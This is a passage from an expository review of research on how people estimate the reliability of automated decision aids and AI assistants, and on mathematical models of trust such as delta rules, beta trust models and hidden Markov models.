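| Simple or two-kernel delta rule | 26–61% |
| Recency-based memory sampling | 0–43% |
| Change-point model | 9–37% |
| No learning | 7–47% |
| Beta-binomial with fixed reliability | 0–9% |
| Contingent sampling | 0–4% |

The two-kernel rule is therefore the best single summary of these groups. In some conditions, though, it and the simple delta rule together described only about a quarter of the clearly classified students. The no-learning model did especially well when the aid's reliability dropped only slightly and then recovered. Some of the students it described may not have been trying to learn.

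The beta-binomial model's poor result is easier to interpret, because the students gave recent outcomes extra weight and the model does not allow for that. The extra weight was reasonable in seven conditions, because the aid's reliability changed. But the two-kernel rule also did best in the constant condition, where the aid was 75% reliable throughout. Students in that condition could not know that the reliability would stay the same, so they may have been prepared for a change.

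Contingent sampling failed because the recency effect had little to do with the actual pattern of errors. The researchers had fixed the number of errors in each block of eight or ten vessels, so a failure made the aid slightly *more* likely to be right next time. Students who had learned this pattern would have raised their estimates after a failure, but the students lowered them.

These students' only task was classifying vessels, and each saw at most 160 recommendations from the aid. An operator with several tasks may stop tracking an aid's record when busy. Someone who has used an aid for thousands of cases may revise their estimate only after something surprising, as in the change-point model.

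### Learning across several tasks

A person who uses one AI system for several kinds of work has to learn how reliable it is at each. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied this with 240 US adults and a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking sentences for grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, in one of six task orders, for 7,200 trials in total. On each trial, the participant either answered or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then estimated the probability that the AI would be right on the next trial.

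To apply Bayes' rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know the strength of each participant's prior. Before each task, they asked participants how reliable they would think the AI was if its next answer turned out to be correct, and if it turned out to be wrong. Someone who starts at 75% and answers 80% and 60% has a prior strength of 4, as if they had already seen 3 successes and 1 failure. Another success would make that 4 successes out of 5, and another failure would make it 3 out of 5. In general, the gap between the two answers is 1 / (strength + 1).

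The researchers then compared each reported change with the change calculated from the beta-binomial model. A slope of 1 would mean that the two were equal on average. The slope was 0.52, so participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, a pattern psychologists call *conservatism*. The benchmark was based on participants' own hypothetical answers, so they also changed their estimates less than those answers implied.

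The figure may exaggerate the shortfall, because hypothetical answers are a noisy measure of prior strength and noise in the benchmark tends to pull a slope towards zero. Many participants' hypothetical answers did not correspond to any sensible prior, so the strictest quality rule left only 3,430 changes in the analysis. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 changes and gave similar slopes, between 0.47 and 0.49.

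The same learner could show both conservatism and the strong reactions to recent outcomes that students showed in the vessel experiments. Take a person with a prior strength of 4 who actually follows a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/20. Under the beta-binomial model, the person's estimate should move 1/5 of the way towards the first outcome, 1/6 of the way towards the second, and 1/14 of the way towards the tenth. It moves only 1/20 of the way each time, so the person looks conservative throughout a ten-trial task. After the sixteenth outcome, the Bayesian steps become smaller than 1/20 and the person starts to overreact, so a researcher who ran 160 trials would mostly see overreaction.

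Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose final estimate for one task was 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could reflect a general optimism about AI, since participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation began with estimates about 8 points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, as long as the analysis did not include the participant's final estimate for that task. Because the order of tasks was random, optimism cannot easily explain this, so at least part of the carryover must come from experience.

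Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting one's expectations of an AI between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A person who knows little about an AI system could reasonably take good performance on one task as a sign that it is well made, and expect somewhat better performance on another. That inference was misleading in this experiment, because someone who had just seen the AI answer picture questions with 90% accuracy might next use it to check grammar, where it was usually wrong.

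### When reported beliefs stay the same

A slope of one half, like the average changes in the face experiment, could come from small changes every time or from many reports that do not change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials to separate these possibilities. It found that 67% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback, and another 9% changed by less than five points.

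The slope therefore depends heavily on which reports the analysis includes. The first row of the table differs slightly from the original 0.52 because the reanalysis assumed a prior strength of 10 for many participants whose hypothetical answers were unusable.

| Reports included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All reports | 0.49 |
| Excluding tasks in which a model with no change fitted the participant best | 0.68 |
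| Only tasks in which the participant changed their report at least twice | 0.72 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.95 |

The analysis behind the last figure leaves out every case in which someone responded too little to change their report at all. Because it selects reports by their result, a figure close to 1 does not show that people learn almost as Bayes' rule requires once they decide to update.

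This selection can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that Bayes' rule calls for a 4-point change after each of three outcomes. Anna ignores the first two outcomes and moves her slider by 4 points after the third. Ben takes in all three outcomes but moves his slider only after the third, by 12 points.

| | Reported change ÷ Bayesian change, moved reports only | The same, all three reports |
|---|---|---|
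| Anna | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 |

If the researcher looks only at reports that changed, Anna appears to be a perfect Bayesian, although she ignored two thirds of the evidence. Ben, who learned from all the evidence, appears to react three times as strongly as he should. A slope near 1 in a large group could be an average over many people like them.

Biswas and colleagues make the same point about selection, and present the 0.95 as a description of how the overall slope arises, not as a learning rate. They also fitted models to 656 of the 720 ten-trial sequences, which gives more direct evidence against Bayesian learning. Among 13 models that predicted a whole sequence from the starting belief and the AI's record, the standard Bayesian (beta-binomial) model fitted best in only 6 sequences. It implied that about 5% of reports would stay the same, but two thirds did. A model in which beliefs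 never change fitted best in 233 sequences, and a delta rule with separate learning rates for successes and failures fitted best in 171.

Ten trials are too few to say with confidence which model describes a particular person. Biswas and colleagues simulated data from known models and then fitted all the models to the data. They recovered the no-change model 60% of the time, the delta rule with two rates 40% of the time, and several other models less than 20% of the time. The BIC also favours the no-change model in short sequences because that model has no parameters to adjust.

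A person's belief may change even when their report does not. Participants may have rounded their answers, left out small changes, or grown tired of the question. About 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task, compared with 29–33% later, which is consistent with both fatigue and growing certainty. Accurate beliefs do not fully explain the unchanged reports. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 trials finished each task with estimates an average of 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others, although both groups had started about equally far off.

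The design of the slider can also affect the results. In the experiments that Gallistel and colleagues used to support the change-point model, the slider stayed at the participant's last answer, so repeating that answer took no effort. Critics have argued that this discouraged small adjustments and made learning look more abrupt than it was. In the vessel experiments, the slider returned to 50% each time, so students had to move it even to repeat an answer. This removes the incentive to leave the slider alone, but it may pull estimates towards 50%.

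### Exposure and noticeable errors

Even someone who remembers every outcome needs many cases to measure reliability precisely. If an aid is 75% reliable, the share of correct recommendations a person happens to see has a standard deviation of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / n),

which is about 14 percentage points after 10 cases, 7 points after 40 and 3 points after 160. Ten trials per task, as in the study of the AI assistant, therefore leave plenty of room for honest error.

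Small declines in reliability are particularly hard to detect. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability. The aids then lost 0, 5 or 10 points of reliability without warning, and their errors were either false alarms or misses. The analysis follows people's first reports of a decline over windows of 20 to 100 trials. A drop from 75% to 70% raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials from 25 to 30, and either number could easily vary by four or five by chance. A drop from 90% to 80% doubles the expected errors from 10 to 20, so an attentive person has a much better chance of noticing it.

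People also have to notice the errors that occur. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability depend on their exposure to the aid and on the *saliency* of its errors, meaning how much the errors stand out. It evaluates both the sensitivity and the calibration of these estimates, since a person can have one without the other. For example, someone who estimates 60%, 65% and 70% for aids that are 70%, 80% and 90% reliable is sensitive to the differences, but poorly calibrated because every estimate is too low.

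*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to mistakes by automated agents, reports that an error stands out more when the person could easily have done the task themselves. The models in this section record each outcome as 1 or 0, so an absurd mistake counts the same as an understandable one. The same paper describes a *first failure effect*, in which the first error a person sees has a strong and lasting influence on how they use the aid. A simple delta rule cannot reproduce this effect, because the influence of an early failure fades with every new case. In the beta-binomial model, a first failure can cause a large drop in estimated reliability if the prior is weak, but it never counts for more than any later failure.

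## How does trust change after an aid succeeds or fails?

Researchers usually track trust, as distinct from reliability estimates, by asking people to rate it after every case. Ratings tend to rise after a success and fall after a failure. Models of these ratings differ in how large the changes are, how long they last and where trust eventually settles.

### Trust as a time series

In 1992, Lee and Moray published one of the first mathematical models of trust in a machine. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, whose two pumps and heater they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults at trials 26 and 40. Trust had been rising slowly but dropped sharply after each fault.

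Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the model as

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), F indicates whether there was a fault, and a is random variation. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how much performance and faults affect trust, and the constants φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial still matters.

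Suppose φ₁ is 0.8, a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and the other terms stay the same. Trust is 2 points below its normal level after the fault, 1.6 points below one trial later, about 1.3 points below two trials later, and so on. Lee (1992) reports this kind of delayed recovery over several trials in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

However, the equation sets no lower limit on trust. With the same numbers, a fault that never ended would eventually lower trust by 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points, which is more than the range of the scale. In the equation, a fault also has the same effect on a newcomer as on someone who has completed hundreds of trials. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model may not apply far beyond the original experiment, because researchers must define performance and faults for each new task.

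### The beta trust model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid both problems by adapting the beta distribution, which the beta-binomial model uses for reliability estimates. Their model has four parameters for each person. The starting values α₀ and β₀ represent the person's initial trust and distrust. Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. Predicted trust is again the mean of the distribution. After nˢ successes and nᶠ failures, this is

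predicted trust = (α₀ + nˢwˢ) / (α₀ + nˢwˢ + β₀ + nᶠwᶠ)

If both weights are 1, the formula is the same as the beta-binomial reliability estimate. Guo and Yang let the weights differ because earlier studies had found that failures affect trust more than successes do. They illustrate this with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. The next table uses these weights with starting values of 70 and 30, which give an initial trust of 70%.

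| Record so far | Trust | After one more success | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 70% | 75% | 47% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 64% | 66% | 56% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 61.9% | 62.1% | 60.7% |

The first failure is very costly, but a failure after 100 cases hardly matters. Trust also always stays between 0% and 100%.

### Where trust settles

Suppose an aid has a constant reliability r. After a large number of cases, n, it has succeeded about rn times and failed about (1 − r)n times. The starting values are now negligible compared with the accumulated weights, and n cancels out:

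long-run trust = rwˢ / [rwˢ + (1 − r)wᶠ]

In terms of odds, the formula is simpler:

odds of long-run trust = [r / (1 − r)] × (wˢ / wᶠ)

With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, the odds are 0.4 times what they would be if trust matched reliability. If a person gives failures more weight than successes, their trust therefore never reaches the aid's true reliability, however long they use it, unless the aid is always right or always wrong. The last column of the table shows average trust at the end of the 40-trial picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues.

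| Aid's reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, weights 20 and 50 | Observed trust after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

If the observed ratings had settled, they would imply that a failure has 1.4 to 2 times the weight of a success. But 40 trials may be too few for initial trust to stop affecting the ratings.

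Trust that settles below the aid's reliability is not necessarily a mistake, either. The participants marked their trust on a line from no trust to complete trust, and nothing indicated that a mark at 80% meant "right in 80% of cases". A person may know that an aid is right 80% of the time and still mark their trust below 80% because its failures have serious consequences.

### Fitting the model to one person

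A new user has provided few ratings, so Guo and Yang also use data from earlier users of the same aid. They first find the four parameters that make each earlier user's ratings most probable. The spread of these values across users becomes the prior, P(θ), where θ stands for the four parameters. For the new user, they choose the θ that maximises

Σ log Beta(tᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) + log P(θ)

The first term measures how well the parameters fit the ratings tᵢ that the new user has given. The second favours parameters that were common among earlier users, and it matters less as ratings accumulate. Between ratings, the parameters stay the same and only the aid's successes and failures change the prediction.

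Guo and Yang tested this on data from 39 people who had flown four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automated detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, indicated whether each set of images contained a threat. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang treated each person in turn as the new user and the other 38 as earlier users. The model received the new user's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the others.

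Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Xu and Dudek's model, OPTIMo. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to OPTIMo because it normally also uses information about the person's behaviour, which Guo and Yang removed so that all three models had the same inputs.

The model's accuracy depended a good deal on how often people reported their trust. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simplest alternative, assuming that trust stays at the last reported rating. Most people's ratings became stable, so this rule might also have done well. The test therefore doesn't show how much the aid's record improves predictions beyond the ratings alone.

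### Do failures count for more?

The experiment by Yang and colleagues provides more detailed evidence because participants chose a picture before seeing the aid's recommendation, so the researchers could separate the aid's failures on cases the person first got right from its failures on cases the person also got wrong. The table gives the average change in trust, in points out of 100. It omits two patterns that almost never occurred, in which the person's final choice differed from both their first choice and the aid's recommendation.

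| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell about three times as far after a failure as it rose after a success. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that failures influence trust more than successes do. Participants in earlier studies had seen only one or two failures, whereas the least reliable aid in this study failed 12 times in 40 trials.

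Much of this difference would appear even if people gave successes and failures equal weight. When trust is 70%, it can rise by at most 30 points but fall by up to 70. In the beta model with equal weights, a failure then lowers trust 70/30 ≈ 2.3 times as much as a success raises it. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 71, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The observed ratios were 2.6 when the person was wrong before and after the advice, and 3.1 when they were right both times. People may therefore give failures some extra weight, but much less than the raw changes suggest.

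When the aid was right, trust rose more if the person's own first answer had been wrong (+1.9) than if it had been right (+1.2). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and regard it as irrational, but it could also be sensible. Under Lee and See's definition, trust is about whether the aid will help a person achieve their goals, and an aid that corrects a mistake has helped more than one that confirms a correct answer. The corresponding difference for failures (−5.0 against −4.2) was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

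When the person's initial answer was right, a wrong recommendation reduced trust in the aid more if the person adopted it (−5.0) than if they rejected it (−3.7). Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. They give the example of two patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly classifies as at low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway and survives, so he may forgive the system more easily than the other, who develops cancer. But participants in the experiment chose whether to follow the advice, so they may have followed it mainly when their trust was high and they had more of it to lose.

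### Three types of people

Guo and Yang noticed that their model predicted some participants much better than others. They grouped the participants by two measures, average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's prediction error, and found three types:

- *Bayesian decision makers* change their trust roughly as the model predicts, and their ratings become stable.
- *Disbelievers* report very low trust throughout.
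- *Oscillators* report trust that swings widely.

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same types in a different kind of task. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found them again among 130 people who did a drone task with aids that were 62–70% reliable. The next table shows their results. The starting trust values are approximate because they come from each group's average parameters.

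| Type | People | Prediction error | Starting trust | Success weight | Failure weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 64% | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 18% | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Across all 130 people, the average weight was higher for failures than for successes (2.57 against 1.64), but the disbelievers caused this difference. The Bayesian decision makers, 70% of the sample, gave failures slightly less weight than successes.

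Even the disbelievers may not have reacted strongly to errors. Their trust started low, and with their average weights, 100 cases with a 66%-reliable aid would lower it only from 18% to 15%. If someone gave successes and failures equal weight, an aid that is usually right would gradually raise their trust. So the model can predict trust that stays low only with a very large weight on failures, even if the person has simply made up their mind.

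The oscillators are harder to interpret as a type because large prediction errors define them. Some may really have changed their minds often, while others may have answered carelessly or followed a rule that the model does not include. It is also less surprising that the studies repeatedly find the same three groups when they sort people by the same two measures. Yang is an author of all three studies.

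### Predicting a person's type

Before the experiment, Chung and Yang's participants completed questionnaires measuring 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed significantly between the types. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect and "masculinity", which here means a belief in distinct gender roles. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic, expected less benefit from automation, and were less inclined to expect it to perform almost perfectly.

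Seven of the 28 comparisons reached significance, but several only just did, and one or two would probably have done so by chance. Low expectations are the best-supported characteristic of disbelievers, because Bhat and colleagues also found them. They also reported that disbelievers were less agreeable, but Chung and Yang found no significant difference in agreeableness.

Chung and Yang then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the seven characteristics, which predicted people's types with 70% accuracy. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would be equally accurate but would miss all the other types, whereas the tree identified 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators. These figures may be too optimistic. Chung and Yang set aside 26 people, a fifth of the sample, for testing, and no whole number of correct predictions out of 26 gives 70.0%. However, 91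 out of 130 does, so the figure may include people whose data they used to build the tree.

### The order of successes and failures

The beta model uses only the total numbers of successes and failures. Like the beta-binomial model, it therefore cannot produce a recency effect and reacts very slowly if a good aid deteriorates.

In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) tested whether the order of good and bad performance affects trust. Eighty people searched a grid for unusual circles alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles they found. The searcher's ability varied from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for the other.

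A model that included earlier trials predicted trust better than one based only on the searcher's current ability. It reduced the error from 0.097 to 0.067 in the first group and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the second. But everyone in a group saw the searchers in the same order, so the model could have learned that order. When Dekarske and colleagues applied each group's model to the other group, the advantage almost disappeared in one case (0.094 against 0.097) and reversed in the other (0.067 against 0.062).

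Past outcomes can improve predictions of trust even if their order doesn't matter. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* describes an experiment in which 53 people did a visual search task with AI recommendations over several weeks. Adding running totals of past outcomes to a model of their trust ratings increased the share of variation explained from 65% to 70%. Running totals, like the parameters of the beta model, don't record the order of outcomes.

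Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, propose a model in which recent performance can affect trust more than earlier performance, and people can react differently to good and bad performance. The model uses one linear equation when performance is below a set level and another when it is above. When trust is near 0% or 100%, performance affects it less, which helps keep it within that range.

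Suppose that bad performance moves trust 40% of the way towards zero, while good performance moves it 10% of the way towards 100. One bad trial would lower trust from 80 to 48, and it would take about nine good trials to recover. Unlike in the beta model, a failure would lower trust by 40% whether it came after ten cases or a thousand.

### Outcomes people do not see

All these models assume that the person learns how well the aid performed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the person doesn't. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI chat assistant, which argued for one of two answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

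When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to resist the unhelpful assistant. A model that used the unhelpful assistant's true record would have wrongly predicted that trust would collapse.

Jones and colleagues also found that people's reliance was high from the start. Reliance fell when the assistant made errors they could see, but grew little when the assistant was right. Reliance that starts high has little room to grow, so this difference may not mean that people react more strongly to failure than to success. The experiment also measured persuasion, which can change for reasons other than trust.

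### Alarms, silence and compliance

The beta model counts false alarms and misses as the same kind of failure, a limitation that Chung and Yang acknowledge. With their 62%-reliable aid, 36 of the 44 alarms were false, while only two of the 56 all-clear signals were wrong. A sensible user would distrust its alarms and trust its all-clear signals, but the model has only one trust value for both.

The model also gives the same trust estimate to two people with the same ratings and the same record of successes and failures, even if one accepts every recommendation and the other rejects them all. Chung and Yang left behaviour out when they sorted people into types, because it depends on workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence as well as trust.

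In a later comparison of the types' behaviour, disbelievers followed the aid without checking the images in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers and 40% for oscillators. Behaviour therefore distinguished disbelievers, whose trust was consistently low, from the other two types, but did not distinguish Bayesian decision makers, whose trust was stable, from oscillators, whose trust swung widely.

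## How can trust be estimated from compliance?

Asking people to rate their trust interrupts their work, and few would keep giving ratings after every recommendation. But an automated aid can often record whether people follow its recommendations, so some researchers treat each choice as evidence about trust. In their models, trust is a *hidden state*, meaning that it can't be observed directly. It changes with experience and affects how likely a person is to comply.

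### Updating a trust estimate

In the simplest version, a person's trust is either high or low. The model needs three kinds of probability:

- *Initial probabilities* give the chance of each state before the first recommendation.
- *Transition probabilities* give the chance of moving from one state to the other between cases. They can depend on events, such as whether the last recommendation was right.
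- *Emission probabilities* give the chance that the person complies in each state.

This is a *hidden Markov model*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest events.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a person's trust is high, and that people comply with 95% of recommendations when their trust is high and 40% when it is low. If this person complies, Bayes' rule gives

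P(high | complied) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.73 ≈ 78%

If the person rejects the recommendation instead,

P(high | rejected) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60) = 0.03 / 0.27 ≈ 11%

A rejection changes the trust estimate more than compliance does, because rejection is 12 times as likely under low trust as under high trust, while compliance is only 2.4 times as likely under high trust as under low trust.

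Now the recommendation turns out to be wrong. Suppose that after an error, high trust stays high with a probability of 70%, and low trust becomes high with a probability of 10%. The new estimate is

- after compliance: 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.1 ≈ 57%
- after rejection: 0.11 × 0.7 + 0.89 × 0.1 ≈ 17%

The same two steps repeat for the next case, starting from this estimate. This procedure is called *filtering*. It also gives the probability that the person who complied will comply again in the next case, which is 0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.40 ≈ 71%.

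An estimate of 57% means that it is uncertain whether the person's trust is high or low, not that they trust the aid moderately. The estimate rises from 11% to 17% after an error because these transition probabilities let low trust recover one time in ten even after an error, which pulls any estimate below 25% upwards.

Researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities from records of people's choices. A common method, the *Baum–Welch algorithm*, starts with guesses at the probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each person was to be in each state at each moment. It then re-estimates the probabilities from those likelihoods, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The algorithm finds two unlabelled patterns of behaviour, and the researchers name the one with more compliance "high trust".

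### A robot that varies how much it explains

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, fitted a model of this kind to data from 196 people who took part online in a simulated search for gunmen. Each person completed three missions of 15 buildings, and half of the buildings contained gunmen. Before entering a building, participants chose light or heavy armour, which determined how much time they would lose.

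| Time spent | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one type of armour. Its recommendations were right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this. In each mission the robot used a different level of *transparency*, the amount of information it gave with its recommendation. At the low level it reported only whether it had found gunmen. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

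The probabilities of moving between high and low trust depended on the current recommendation, whether the previous one had been right, and the transparency level. In the fitted model, participants had an 87% probability of starting in the high-trust state. Participants in that state accepted 97.9% of recommendations, and those in the low-trust state rejected 99.7%. A parallel model estimated workload from response times, which averaged about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload.

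Akash and colleagues then let the robot choose its transparency level. Adding actions and a goal to a hidden Markov model produces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Here the goal was to reduce the time lost through armour choices and participants' response times. For each building, the robot calculated how well each transparency level would work in each state, weighted the results by its current estimates of how likely each state was, and chose the best level.

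When the robot's goal gave equal weight to armour choices and time, it never showed the thermal images, because people took too long to study them. When armour choices had much more weight, it showed the images if it estimated that high trust was very likely. The images let participants check a recommendation they might otherwise have followed automatically.

Two further studies, with 100 and 97 participants, tested these policies. Always showing the images led to the best armour choices and the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both measures. One of them led to better armour choices than constant medium transparency, but slower responses. A designer could use the weights to choose a compromise between accuracy and speed. The studies compared adaptive policies only with fixed levels, so they do not show how much the trust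 estimate contributed. The robot could also have varied its display without estimating trust, using only its current recommendation and latest result.

### Is the hidden state still trust?

Because these emission probabilities are so close to 0% and 100%, the hidden state is almost the same as the choice. If trust is estimated at 60%, one act of compliance raises the estimate to 99.8% and one rejection lowers it to 3%, so earlier choices hardly affect it. The model of Akash and colleagues is therefore nearly equivalent to a simpler model that has no hidden state and predicts compliance from the person's last choice, the last outcome, the current recommendation and the transparency level.

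The trust state also changes in ways that an attitude probably would not. The probability of moving to high trust, or staying there, was above 91% after a heavy-armour recommendation and lower after a light-armour one. Akash and colleagues attribute the difference to caution, since wrongly wearing heavy armour adds only four seconds.

Someone who knew the robot's exact reliability and had no other evidence should have chosen heavy armour every time, whatever the robot recommended. After a light-armour recommendation, the chance of gunmen is still 30%, so light armour takes 0.3 × 23 + 0.7 × 3 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person who reasoned this way would appear to switch between high and low trust whenever the recommendation changed, even though their attitude stayed the same.

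The model's emission probabilities are probably sharp because they depend only on the trust state. The recommendation and the transparency level can therefore affect compliance only by changing that state. If people accept recommendations of heavy armour and reject recommendations of light armour, the model can represent this only as a rapid change in trust. If the emission probabilities also depended on the recommendation, behaviour could change while trust stayed the same.

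This matters if a designer wants to know whether people have the right attitude to the robot, but not much if the robot only needs to predict compliance. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust causes compliance, citing earlier studies that found a correlation between the two, and did not check their estimates against trust ratings.

### Estimating trust every few seconds

Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) combines trust ratings with behaviour, which Guo and Yang left out of their comparison. Xu (2016) describes the full model in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* and tests it on 21 people who supervised a simulated drone. The drone was meant to follow coastlines, roads and other boundaries, and the person could take over the steering at any time. Taking over corresponds to rejecting a recommendation.

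OPTIMo represents trust as a number between 0 and 1 and updates it every few seconds:

new trust = old trust + constant + a × performance + b × change in performance + random variation

In the model, the chance of an intervention depends on trust, any recent change in trust, and whether the person had another reason to take over, such as steering the drone to a new boundary. The model also uses the trust ratings people gave after each session and the buttons they pressed during it to report that they had gained trust, lost trust or noticed no change. Xu estimated the weights separately for each person.

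For one participant whom Xu describes in detail, the model learned from five sessions and predicted the next five. It correctly predicted whether the person would intervene in 72% of the three-second periods, and what they would report with the buttons in 70%. Its typical error for trust ratings was 0.09. The 72% is hard to judge without knowing how often the person intervened, because if they did so in 28% of the periods, always predicting "no intervention" would have been as accurate.

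This person's weights also imply that small changes in trust strongly affect behaviour. When trust is steady, the probability of an intervention is 99.6% at a trust level of 0.80 but only 9% at 0.85. A recent drop in trust has an even stronger effect. At full trust, a drop of 0.004 makes an intervention almost certain, and the first sign of a drone failure lowers trust by about 0.012. An intervention by this person therefore mainly indicates that the drone has just started to fail.

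Xu's data contain evidence both for and against using behaviour to estimate trust. Across participants, trust ratings were more strongly related to how often a person intervened than to how often the drone failed. But when people repeated the same flights, their trust ratings changed significantly while they intervened about as often as before, so an estimate based only on interventions would have missed the change.

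### A model of AI advice with three trust states

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) applied a hidden Markov model to decisions people made with advice from an AI. The 245 participants judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. The AI was right about 15 of them, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They earned 10 points for a correct decision and lost points for a wrong one, 5 in one group and 20 in the other.

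The initial probabilities depended on the participant's background and the first task. The transition and emission probabilities depended on the details of the current task, the penalty for errors, whether the AI had been right on the previous task, and whether the participant had accepted its advice on that task. Li and colleagues tried models with two to six states and found that three gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. They labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted advice.

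To test the hidden Markov model, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the participants and predicted the choices of the rest. Their measure, *macro-F1*, averages a score for predicting acceptance and a score for predicting rejection, so a model cannot do well by always predicting the more common choice. The hidden Markov model beat all five alternatives: three general-purpose prediction methods, a model in which people weigh costs against benefits, and an earlier model that specifies an equation for changes in trust.

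Li and colleagues regard trust as an emotion and contrast it with the weighing of costs and benefits. Comparing their hidden Markov model with a cost–benefit model gives only weak evidence that emotion drives reliance, because the cost–benefit model used only the AI's past accuracy and the size of the penalties. It had no information about the income cases, so it could not predict when a participant would find the advice surprising. The hidden Markov model's advantage over the general-purpose methods is more informative, because those methods had the same kinds of information.

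Removing the previous outcome from either the transition or the emission probabilities made predictions significantly worse. This suggests that an AI's success or failure affects the next choice directly as well as through the hidden state. Removing the task details and penalties from the emission probabilities made no significant difference. A higher penalty made all three states more stable, by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

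The transitions only partly fit the trust labels. People in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice, as one would expect. But people in the low state were also more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice, by 19 points. If the state were simply trust, accepting correct advice should have helped them leave the low state. This estimate may rest on few cases, because people in the low state accept advice less often, but it is a reason for caution about the label.

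### Setting acceptance equal to trust

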